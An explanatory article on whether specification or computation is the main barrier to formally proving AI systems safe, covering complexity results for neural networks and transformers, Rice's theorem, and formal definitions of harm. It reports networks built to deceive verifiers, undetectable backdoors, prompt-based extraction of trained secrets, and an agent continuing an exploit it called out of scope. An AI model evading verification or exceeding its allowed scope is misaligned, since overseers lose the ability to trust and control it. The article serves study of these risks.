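# Is Specification or Computation the Main Obstacle to Proving AI Safe?

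## What a proof of safety needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers require. Engineers have long applied it to microchips, flight controllers and small critical programs. Some researchers want to extend it to artificial intelligence, including large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Testing can expose failures in these models but cannot show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

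A proof would rule out such surprises if its assumptions hold. It needs a mathematical definition of "safe" and a computationally feasible way to check that the model meets it. Researchers disagree about which of these is the main obstacle.

### System, world model, specification

A safety proof establishes that system M, in world model W, satisfies specification S. M is a mathematical description of the system, W describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and S states what the system must or must not do. A verifier is the procedure that determines whether M satisfies S in W.

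Dalrymple and colleagues, who use these parts to define a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, give a formal version. M is a policy: a function from everything the system has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. W takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next (a set, because the modeller may not know the right probabilities). S assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. If S gives the probability of a serious accident, for instance, the guarantee might read

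$$V_S(M, W) \subseteq [0,\ 10^{-6}].$$

A claim about only a system's inputs and outputs, such as "the program returns a sorted list", needs no W. But "nobody gets hurt" is a claim about outcomes, and it isn't precise until someone supplies a model of how outputs lead to injuries.

Ordinary software shows the form at its simplest. Lean is a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, a tool in which people or AI systems write proofs and a program checks them. The project's site, Lean (2026), displays a theorem about a version of the compression library zlib that an AI system translated into Lean and then proved correct. With the notation tidied, it states that for all data d, compression levels ℓ and size limits N,

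$$|d| \le N \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, \ell),\, N) = d.$$

Compress a file, decompress the result, and you get the file back. That is S in full, and it leaves nothing to interpretation.

The same program also shows how a true theorem can coexist with faults. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent fuzzed the code, meaning it fed the code malformed inputs and watched for crashes. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a 156-byte archive labeled as containing several exabytes of data would crash the program. The module that reads archive headers had no theorems, so S was missing there. The agent also found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the code that supports every Lean program. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, so the description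 of M was false.

Neural networks have this last problem too. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where a computer can evaluate $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ as 0 or as 1 depending on the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour in response. These networks could mislead every verifier tested, because each verifier had bounded the behaviour of the real-number network, while the harmful behaviour occurred in the deployed one.

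Errors in W about the world outside the system undermine a proof in a similar way. In discussing road tests, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. A proof based on a model of the earlier traffic would still be mathematically valid but would no longer apply to the road. Small errors also add up. If W is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proven safe over n steps relative to W is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that bound is only about 37%.

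### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that the specification and world model capture what people meant and how the world behaves. A system can easily meet a specification that fails to capture what people meant. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an essay from the programming newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of a function named "inc" that ought to add one to a number but subtracts one. The code is still provably correct if the specification requires only that the function turn integers into integers.

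A subtler case is "leftpad", a small routine that pads text to a given width. Programmers have proved several versions correct, yet most of them misalign some text on the screen. The proofs establish that the output has the right length, for some definition of length. Users want text that looks aligned, which depends on fonts, the operating system and the rules of Unicode, whose core specification runs to 1,243 pages. The verification is fine but the validation fails, and no further work on the proof would have revealed that.

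Proof can help with parts of validation, for example by deriving one world model from a more basic one. But a person eventually has to compare a formula with an intention or a measurement, and that comparison is not a proof. It is not always clear whether a mistake lies in the specification or in an assumption, as Computer Things concedes. Published proofs of binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list, assumed integers of unlimited size, and real programs overflowed. One can call that a wrong specification or a false assumption about the machine.

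### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never passes a system that violates the specification, and complete if it passes every system that meets it. Either property is easy to get alone. A verifier that never returns "true" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues note that a search for bad inputs that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete if it runs on the deployed network, since a correct network has no bad inputs to find. It is unsound because the search may have missed one. Soundness matters more for safety, because passing a bad system is more dangerous than failing to pass a good one.

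Even proof assistants can accept invalid proofs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean accepting a bogus proof of the theorem. The company had found a text-slicing function whose logical definition returned an empty string in an extreme case, while the compiled code returned the whole string. Together these imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel, the small program that checks Lean's proofs, was not at fault. The proof worked only with an option that tells Lean to trust its compiler as well, and a list of the proof's axioms shows that it relied on this option.

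That list is useful because a formal proof is a certificate, a record that lets others check a result without repeating the search for it. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. People can therefore rely on a checked proof without trusting, or even understanding, whatever found it.

### How hard a checking problem can be

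Theorists classify problems by worst-case complexity, which is how fast the time or memory needed to solve the hardest instances grows with their size, n. They consider polynomial growth (like n² or n³) manageable and exponential growth (like 2ⁿ) hopeless for large n.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For ReLU networks, which use a simple kind of artificial neuron, "Does this network misbehave somewhere in this region of inputs?" is such a problem, because a single bad input proves the "yes". coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. It includes "Does the network behave well everywhere in the region?", since a bad input proves that the answer is "no". Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows that broad families of these questions about ReLU networks are NP-complete and coNP-complete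 respectively, meaning that they belong to the class and are at least as hard as any problem in it. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers.) Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

Safety claims tend to have the coNP form, which puts the developer at a disadvantage. An attacker who finds a failure can show it immediately, but a developer whose system has no failures may have no comparably short proof of that.

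PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. A typical one is deciding whether the first player in a board game can force a win, which means considering a reply to every possible move. EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory, and for its hardest problems, provably no method solves every case in polynomial time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that one of these problems is deciding whether a transformer, the kind of network inside most language models, accepts any input at all when its arithmetic has fixed precision.

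A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every instance of it correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) found that a similar question is undecidable for an idealised kind of transformer. The question becomes decidable when the transformer's numbers have a fixed width, but it is still hard in general. All of these results, including the hardness proofs, are about whole classes of problems, so a particular network may still be easy to check.

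### Three properties of one model

Take a single language model and three things one might want to prove about it:

(a) its answer to one given prompt survives small, bounded changes to the numerical encoding of that prompt;

(b) it never outputs a string from a fixed, finite list;

(c) it never gives harmful advice.

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Joined together, the lists make the prompt a single point x* in a space of many dimensions. Write g(x) for the text that the model generates from a point x with its random choices switched off. Property (a) is then

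$$\forall x:\ \|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) = g(x^*).$$

This property is called local robustness. Neural-network verifiers target it most often, though usually for classifiers, which output a class label instead of generated text. Deciding whether it is worth having is part of validation. Most points near x* don't correspond to any text a person could type.

For (b), let B be the list, P the set of all prompts that fit within the model's input limit, and M(p, r) the output for prompt p and random choices r:

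$$\forall p \in P,\ \forall r:\ \text{no string in } B \text{ occurs in } M(p, r).$$

Again the formula is complete as it stands and needs no world model. Checking it is another matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens, so trying them all is out of the question. (A developer could put a filter behind the model instead, but M would then be the model plus the filter, and the proof would mostly concern the filter.)

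Property (c) can borrow the same outline:

$$\forall p \in P,\ \forall r:\ \neg\,\mathrm{Harmful}(M(p, r)).$$

"Harmful" is a name without a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues use nearly the same example to show where specification gets difficult. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens afterwards, so a robust definition needs a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then someone has to identify beliefs from the network's internals. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm, no matter how much they know.

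They do sketch a formal definition. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. This is real progress on the logic of "harm", but somebody still has to specify the value of every outcome, the default for every context, and the causal model that connects advice to outcomes. They call the definition only a starting point.

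There are quicker ways to make (c) formal, but each replaces it with a different property. A list of forbidden phrases turns (c) into (b). A learned specification, in which a second trained model decides what counts as harmful, gives a definite formula, but a proof of it shows only that the second model never classifies the first model's outputs as harmful. Bollig makes the related point that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, we would probably not need a neural network to tell them apart.

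### A test with two imaginary aids

One way to tell which obstacle blocks a proof is to imagine removing each one separately. This test is original to this reference. Suppose first that we have a free verifier, which needs no computing resources and decides any property we can state, including properties that no real algorithm could decide. Suppose separately that we have a free specifier, which supplies a correct formal definition of any concept we name. An obstacle is binding for a proof if removing that obstacle alone would make the proof possible. The test applies only to true claims, since false ones have no proof, and its result may differ from property to property.

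The free verifier would immediately determine whether (a) and (b) hold. The free specifier wouldn't help, because we already have the formulas. So if we can't prove (a) or (b) for a large model, computation is the obstacle. For a network small enough for existing tools, neither specification nor computation is an obstacle.

The main obstacle is less clear for property (c). The free verifier alone could only check whatever stand-in for "harmful" we manage to write. The free specifier alone would give us the right definition, but we would still have to check it over every prompt, and the definition would probably refer to effects in the world. Neither aid supplies W. Even if we knew exactly what harm means, we would not know what a reader will do with a paragraph about medication. If we already had a world model and checking the correct definition against it took little computation, specification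 would be the only obstacle for (c). Otherwise, we would need both aids.

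## The case that computation is the first obstacle

Properties (a) and (b) already have complete formulas. If nobody can check even those for a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable language models), then a perfect definition of harm would not produce a proof of safety either. This is the core of the computation-first position, and Großmann (2026) makes it his second argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He doubts that anyone can define alignment in general, but he also argues that even narrow targets, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions, are generally infeasible to certify across open-ended use. His evidence comes from complexity theory, and the earliest neural-network results he cites, from 2017, concern networks unrelated to language.

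### A logic puzzle inside a network

The basic verification question for a ReLU network, called reachability, is whether any input in an allowed set leads to an output in a second given set. If the second set consists of bad outputs, a "yes" means that the network can fail. Local robustness fits this form. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) points out that the points within ε of a given input form a box when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, and that a robustness verifier checks whether any point in the box leads to a wrong answer.

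Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found errors in both halves of the proof and repaired them. The half that shows hardness starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. If a computer can quickly turn any such formula into a reachability question with the same answer, a fast method for reachability would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

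Here is a formula with two clauses:

$$(A \lor B \lor C) \land (\lnot A \lor B \lor \lnot C).$$

The matching network has three inputs a, b and c, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A ReLU unit computes max(0, t) for some weighted sum t, and one unit per clause is enough:

$$y_1 = 1 - \max\big(0,\ 1 - (a + b + c)\big),$$

$$y_2 = 1 - \max\big(0,\ 1 - ((1-a) + b + (1-c))\big).$$

Each of these equals 1 if its clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds them to get y, so y = 2 exactly when both clauses are true. For example, y = 2 when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. Changing c to 1 makes the second clause false, so y drops to 1.

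The trouble is that a network accepts any real numbers. With a = b = c = 1/2, the literals in each clause add up to 3/2, which is more than 1, so y = 2 again. This happens for every 3-SAT formula, including those with no solution, so the translation is worthless unless something rules out fractions. Sälzer and Lange's repair gives each input x an additional output,

$$z = \max\left(0, \tfrac12 - x\right) + \max\left(0, x - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12 = \left|x - \tfrac12\right| - \tfrac12.$$

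The two ReLU terms together give the distance from x to 1/2, so z = 0 only if that distance is exactly 1/2, which means x is 0 or 1. An output counts as bad if y = 2 and z = 0 for all three inputs. The network can produce a bad output exactly when the formula has a solution.

Katz and colleagues had used a different gadget for the same purpose, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to let through only inputs near 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1, the input x = 0.2 gives 0 and gets through. In fact everything between 0 and 1 does. (They later fixed this themselves, in another way.)

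A formula with n variables and m clauses needs only 2n + m ReLU units. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, that's 600 units, which is tiny by modern standards, but the variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

The difficulty remains in simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it arises even with a single hidden layer and a single output. They subtract a penalty for each failed clause from the sum of the distances |x − 1/2|. For n inputs between 0 and 1, that sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The output therefore equals n/2 exactly when the inputs are a solution. The weights need only three values, which are zero, one positive value and one negative value. Narrow networks are hard too. Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness with four units per layer, as long as the network may be deep. They also cover smooth replacements for ReLU that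 are common in language models, such as GELU and Swish. That result needs six units per layer and applies to a version of the question that tolerates small errors.

### Certificates for failure and for safety

The other half of the proof is meant to show that reachability belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used a bad input as the certificate for a "yes" answer, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that a bad input of manageable length always exists.

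Sälzer and Lange chose a different certificate, a list that records whether each ReLU unit is active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs 0). Given the list, every unit computes a linear function, so the problem becomes a linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities that computers can solve in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange's extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), uses the same idea to supply the missing bound. It shows that if a network has any bad input, it has one of polynomial size, so a counterexample does work as a short certificate.

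A safe network has no counterexample, but one could prove it safe by going through every list of active and inactive units and showing that each resulting linear program has no solution. This is fast if the number of ReLU units stays below some fixed limit, which is why Sälzer and Lange regard that number as the source of the difficulty. But k units allow up to 2ᵏ lists, and for the network with 600 units, 2ᵏ is more than 10¹⁸⁰. Good verifiers eliminate many lists at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth on the hardest cases.

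No proof format is likely to give every safe network a short proof. If one did, so that every safe network had a certificate of polynomial size that a computer could check in polynomial time, the question "Is this network safe?" would be in NP. Because that question is also coNP-complete, NP and coNP would then be the same class, which most theorists doubt.

An AI system that is better at writing proofs can find short proofs faster, but it can't find a short proof of a statement that has none.

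Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, extend this to language models, with a property very close to (b). They limit the length of prompts and outputs and add a "judge", a program that decides whether an output leaks protected content. Deciding whether some prompt and some random choices lead to a leak is NP-complete. Certifying that none do is coNP-complete, even when the judge only looks for an exact match with one string.

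Relaxing the requirement can make the exact problem harder. If the developer accepts a leak probability of up to 1% per prompt, a single leaking run no longer proves a violation, because the verifier has to know what fraction of all possible random choices lead to a leak. Feng and Stiller prove that certification is then complete for coNP^PP, which is roughly coNP with the added ability to solve such counting problems in one step. Sampling avoids the counting, with a small chance of error, if the probability is clearly above or below the limit. But sampling only checks one prompt at a time, and the guarantee has to cover all of them.

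### How hard transformers can be

The "model" in those theorems can be any polynomial-time program, a much wider class than transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied transformers and placed no limit on the length of the input. The EXPSPACE result mentioned earlier relies on these assumptions.

An ordinary transformer uses softmax attention, in which each position in the text scores the other positions and takes a weighted average of their information. Bergsträßer and colleagues analyse unique hard attention instead, in which each position copies information from the single highest-scoring position, breaking ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost one. Word order enters only through masks, which stop a position from attending to later ones (or to earlier ones). The transformer gives a yes-or-no answer at the last position, and the problem is to decide whether any input, of any length,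 gets a "yes". If "yes" stands for a forbidden output, this is the opposite of property (b), with no limit on the prompt's length.

The proof relies on the fact that small transformers can check very long counts. For example, an input might list the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. A transformer can check this list by comparing each number with the one before it. With N-bit numbers the list has 2ᴺ entries, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially in N. Bergsträßer and colleagues then stack many such lists as the rows of a grid. Attention can find the cell directly above by looking up the most recent earlier entry with the same number, so the transformer can compare neighbours both horizontally and vertically.

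This is enough to check a solution to a tiling puzzle on a grid 2ᴺ cells wide, and such puzzles can encode any computation that uses an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether the transformer ever answers "yes" is therefore as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. It also follows that some transformers whose size is polynomial in n accept no input shorter than $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10.

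No deployed model could read such an input, because its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, holds far fewer tokens than the network has parameters. Under this limit, a failing prompt is a short certificate, so finding failures is back in NP and excluding them is back in coNP. Both problems are still hard in the worst case, but they are far below EXPSPACE.

The type of attention is a further gap. Hard-attention transformers can recognise everything that fixed-precision softmax transformers can, so limits on what the former can recognise also apply to the latter, but hardness of verification doesn't carry over in the same way. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers can describe such long inputs. They credit Sälzer and colleagues with showing earlier that fixed-precision transformers that mix soft and hard attention are at least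 NEXP-hard to verify (NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time). The rule for breaking ties also matters. If positions attend only to earlier ones, the problem is EXPSPACE-hard when ties go to the right but in NEXP when every tie goes to the left.

The hardness proof needs only integers of fixed size, so limiting numerical precision does not avoid the result. But the proof also needs transformers that implement enormous counters. Whether training ever produces these is an open question, and the evidence so far is mixed. The theorem is therefore good evidence against a fast general checker for hard-attention transformers, but rather weak evidence about any particular chatbot.

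### Rice's theorem and its scope

Some writers make the stronger claim that checking safety is impossible, not just slow. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever performs some forbidden action. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q with the forbidden action disabled and then performs that action. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Alfonseca and colleagues used this argument in 2021 to claim that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system.

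The theorem applies to what programs do, not to how they are written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which is easy to decide. This exception helps little with proving safety, because safety is mostly about behaviour.

More importantly, the theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights, finite precision and a bounded context has only finitely many possible prompts, and each prompt has finitely many possible outputs up to a length limit. An algorithm could in principle check them all, so properties like (b) are decidable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for a fixed finite system but argues that the impossibility returns once a system can keep modifying itself.

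This does not conflict with papers that call transformers Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, because those results concern idealised models. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that transformers which write out intermediate steps are equivalent to Turing machines. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, because otherwise attention cannot stay focused on single positions as the input grows. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports only one known result of this kind for softmax transformers that stay the same at every input length. That result needs numbers whose precision grows with the running time of the simulated machine, which deployed models do not have.

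The theorem comes closer to applying to agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, for instance to write files and read them later. The files act as a memory that can keep growing, even though the network never changes.

Bournez and colleagues show how much the number of steps matters, using a ReLU network that repeatedly receives its own output as its next input. They ask whether any starting point in a given box leads to a bad region. If the question includes a step limit T and the cost may grow with T itself, the problem is NP-complete. If T is an ordinary binary number, so that a few dozen digits can stand for an astronomical number of steps, it is NEXP-complete. With no limit it is undecidable. Their network stores its memory in the digits of four exact numbers, which real hardware cannot do, but an agent with files doesn't need that trick. A step limit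 on the agent would make the problem decidable again, at a possibly exponential cost. (Strictly speaking, every physical disk is finite too. Nobody could ever enumerate its states, so this is little comfort.)

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers Alfonseca and colleagues. Its main point is that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for arbitrary programs, while developers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The point is logically correct, and it defeats any argument that goes straight from Rice's theorem to "this system cannot be proved safe".

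CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. That advice has held up less well, because coding agents now routinely write and run their own programs, and much of their usefulness depends on it.

### Counting the prompts

For a language model without tools, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ prompts per second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to get through the 50,000¹⁰ (about 10⁴⁷) ten-token prompts counted earlier. Ten tokens is only a short sentence, and each further token multiplies the number of prompts by 50,000.

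*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a black-box verifier, which sees only a model's outputs, must try every prompt in the worst case. Suppose it passes a model after trying every prompt but one. Another model could give the same outputs on all of those prompts and a forbidden string on the remaining one. The verifier cannot tell the two models apart, so it would pass the second as well and is therefore not sound.

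This problem also arises in practice. Feng and Stiller trained two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise made-up 16-character secrets and then to refuse requests for them. For each secret they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims and the format of the answer. When they ran every prompt, at least one extracted the secret in 30 of 48 cases. An auditor who tried 256 prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of those 30 cases. Many of the leaks were rare, and when only one of the 4,096 prompts leaks the secret, an auditor has to try 3,892 for a 95% chance of finding it.

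Even the complete check covered only 4,096 prompts, run one at a time. When Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in batches of eight, the verdict changed in one case. In that same case, a separate automated search that was not limited to those prompts also extracted the secret.

But the number 10⁴⁷ says nothing about a verifier that can read the weights. Take a model that answers with one of two tokens, one of which is forbidden. It has a single attention head, a component that computes one weighted average over the prompt. The token at position i gets a positive weight bᵢ and contributes a value vᵢ, both of which depend only on that token and its position. The model produces the forbidden token when

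$$\beta + \frac{\sum_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i b_i} > 0,$$

where β is a constant. The denominator is positive, so we can multiply by it and get the equivalent condition

$$\sum_i b_i(\beta + v_i) > 0.$$

Every term now involves only one token, so the verifier can find the most dangerous prompt by picking the token with the largest term at each position separately. For ten positions, this takes 50,000 × 10 = 500,000 evaluations and covers all 10⁴⁷ prompts.

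Feng and Stiller extend this method to models that first process short stretches of neighbouring tokens and then apply one head to the whole prompt. The method stops working with two heads side by side, because clearing the denominators no longer separates the tokens, and exact certification is coNP-complete. It is also coNP-complete for two successive layers that each attend to the whole prompt, even with one head per layer, because each token's contribution to the second layer depends on the other tokens. Large language models have many such layers, with many heads in each.

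So the count rules out exhaustive testing, and it also prevents anyone who can reach a model only through a web interface from proving it safe. For a developer who has the weights, the case that computation is the first obstacle has to rest on the coNP results. Those results concern worst cases and depend on the unproved but widely believed assumption that such problems have no fast solution.

### What the worst case leaves open

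Nobody would train the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula. Although 3-SAT is NP-complete, programs solve many large formulas quickly. Verifiers likewise succeed on many real networks, though these are far smaller than frontier models. Großmann concedes that his worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. A verifier can also be both sound and fast if it gives up completeness and is allowed to answer "unknown". No theorem described here rules out that such a verifier would return "true" for a particular frontier model.

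For a model that already exists, however, this reply shows only that a proof isn't ruled out. Someone still has to find a structure in the weights that lets a verifier handle huge numbers of prompts together, as the structure of the single attention head did. Ordinary training doesn't aim for such a structure, and the results on two layers suggest that it is easily lost. Verification of simpler networks has progressed for a decade, but Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as still "largely out of reach".

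Hard cases can also be created deliberately. Feng and Stiller cite Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure will detect. Anyone who receives a model from someone else therefore cannot assume that it is typical.

The claim may also be false, as property (b) is when taken literally. Unrestricted sampling gives every token some positive probability, so a forbidden string can always appear by chance. A user can also paste the string into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. To get a claim that could be true, the developer has to choose a decoding rule that excludes unlikely tokens and leave out prompts that contain the string. These changes to the specification are small, but they show that even the easy formula needed some thought.

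The other common reply is that designers can choose networks that are easy to check. Sälzer and Lange think it unlikely that anyone will find a practically useful class of ReLU networks for which reachability takes polynomial time. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for transformers that cannot encode large counters. One existing method is to limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this works poorly for transformers, because it weakens the sharp attention that makes them useful and still gives weak guarantees. Whether systems designed for verification could compete is a question for the guaranteed safe AI programme. In any case, this reply applies only to future models, because changing a frontier model's architecture means training a new model.

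Agarwal and colleagues translate a transformer into a weighted automaton, a much simpler kind of machine for which verification methods already exist. In principle this approach would apply to existing models, but so far they treat only transformers with one layer, and the automaton is an approximation. The translation also requires a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation, up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of only two, the table already has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, so the method again requires too much computation for enumeration.

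The filter behind the model, mentioned earlier, does work today. Feng and Stiller note that a trusted filter guarantees that no flagged output gets through, whatever the network does, because it replaces every flagged output with a known safe one. This addresses property (b), but not (a), which concerns how the network itself responds to small changes in its input. For (c), the filter would itself need the missing definition of "harmful".

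## The case that specification is the first obstacle

Suppose that checking a formula took no computation. A developer could then settle properties (a) and (b) for any frontier model at once. Researchers who consider specification the first obstacle argue that this developer still couldn't prove the claim that most people care about, because nobody has written an acceptable formula for "it never gives harmful advice". The hardness results would be irrelevant to that claim, because they concern how much computation it takes to check a formula that has already been written.

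### Tasks that nobody can write down

Engineers tend to use neural networks for tasks that they can't capture in rules. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues made this point in a 2022 paper on verified AI, where one example is the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians. A correctness theorem for such a network N would have to look like this:

$$\forall x:\ N(x) = \text{pedestrian} \iff x \text{ shows a pedestrian}.$$

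The left side is a calculation on pixels, but the right side is written only in English. Seshia and colleagues call such perceptual tasks hard, "if not impossible", to specify formally. One could replace the right side with "most people would say that x shows a pedestrian", but that describes people's opinions instead of giving the verifier a formula, and nobody has collected those opinions for every possible image.

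They suggest starting with the car as a whole. A requirement might be that a moving car always keeps some minimum distance δ from the nearest obstacle:

$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{speed}(t) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{distance}(t) \ge \delta.$$

This specification, S, is fine because distance can be measured without defining pedestrians in terms of pixels. The difficulty is now in the world model, W, which has to describe the traffic and the sensors' errors. Seshia and colleagues note that engineers may not even know how many road users are nearby, or what kind they are.

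The same approach works for some narrow AI services. A program that recommends insulin doses could be required to keep the patient's blood glucose between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre. Dalrymple and colleagues say that task-specific services often allow a definition of safety that fits their context, while general-purpose assistants may need a broad definition of harm. An assistant that answers questions about medicine, divorce and roof repairs has no single quantity to measure afterwards.

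### What the text leaves open

A paragraph that recommends ibuprofen for a headache helps most readers, but it can cause bleeding in a reader with a stomach ulcer. Write H(t, r) = 1 if text t harms reader r, and 0 if it doesn't. A rule P that looks only at the text has to give one verdict on t for everybody. If there are two readers with

$$H(t, r_1) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H(t, r_2) = 1,$$

then P is wrong about one of them. It either blocks advice that would have helped r₁ or allows advice that harms r₂. This holds whether P is a list of phrases or a very large trained classifier. Giving P the whole conversation helps if the reader has mentioned the ulcer, but not if the reader doesn't know about it.

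A cautious developer could forbid any text that would harm at least one possible reader. That rule is logically sound, but almost all useful medical advice would harm some possible reader, so a model would have to refuse nearly every medical question to satisfy it.

The alternative rule forbids advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, so its formula no longer mentions the reader. But even with a perfect way of identifying a model's beliefs, a model that had never learned about ulcers could recommend ibuprofen to everyone and still satisfy the rule. A developer could make the rule easier to satisfy by removing medical knowledge from the training data.

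A proof of the belief rule would still be useful, because it would exclude harm that the model represents as harm. There is some evidence that current models make judgments of this kind. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, noted that its peers were doing it, and continued. A rule against actions that the agent classifies as out of scope would have covered this case. But a sentence in a transcript is only an output, and a proof about beliefs would have to establish that such sentences match the computation that selects the action.

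### A causal definition of harm

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Joseph Halpern, sketch a formal definition of harm that follows 2022 work by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern. The definition has three parts. A causal model lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person concerned. An outcome counts as bad if its utility is below a default utility d.

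Suppose that action x was followed by outcome o. In slightly simplified form, x harmed the person if there is an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ such that choosing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and

$$u(o) < d \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < u(o').$$

In simple cases, "caused" means that o′ would have happened if the action had been x′.

Now apply this to the headache. The chatbot can answer "take ibuprofen" or "ask a pharmacist first". Assume that readers follow the advice and that the pharmacy is closed until morning, so anyone who gets the second answer has a headache all evening. Relief has utility 1, a lasting headache 0.8 and bleeding 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and so are the percentages below.) The verdicts depend on d:

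| Reader | Answer | Outcome | Utility | Harm if d = 0.8? | Harm if d = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ulcer | Take ibuprofen | Relief | 1 | No | No |
| No ulcer | Ask a pharmacist | Headache | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Ulcer | Take ibuprofen | Bleeding | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Ulcer | Ask a pharmacist | Headache | 0.8 | No | No |

With d = 0.8, an unhelpful answer does not count as harm, because the chatbot is not required to relieve anyone's headache. With d = 1, sending a healthy reader to the pharmacist counts as harm, because the other answer would have cured the headache. Giving the ulcer patient the same answer does not count as harm, because the only alternative would have been worse.

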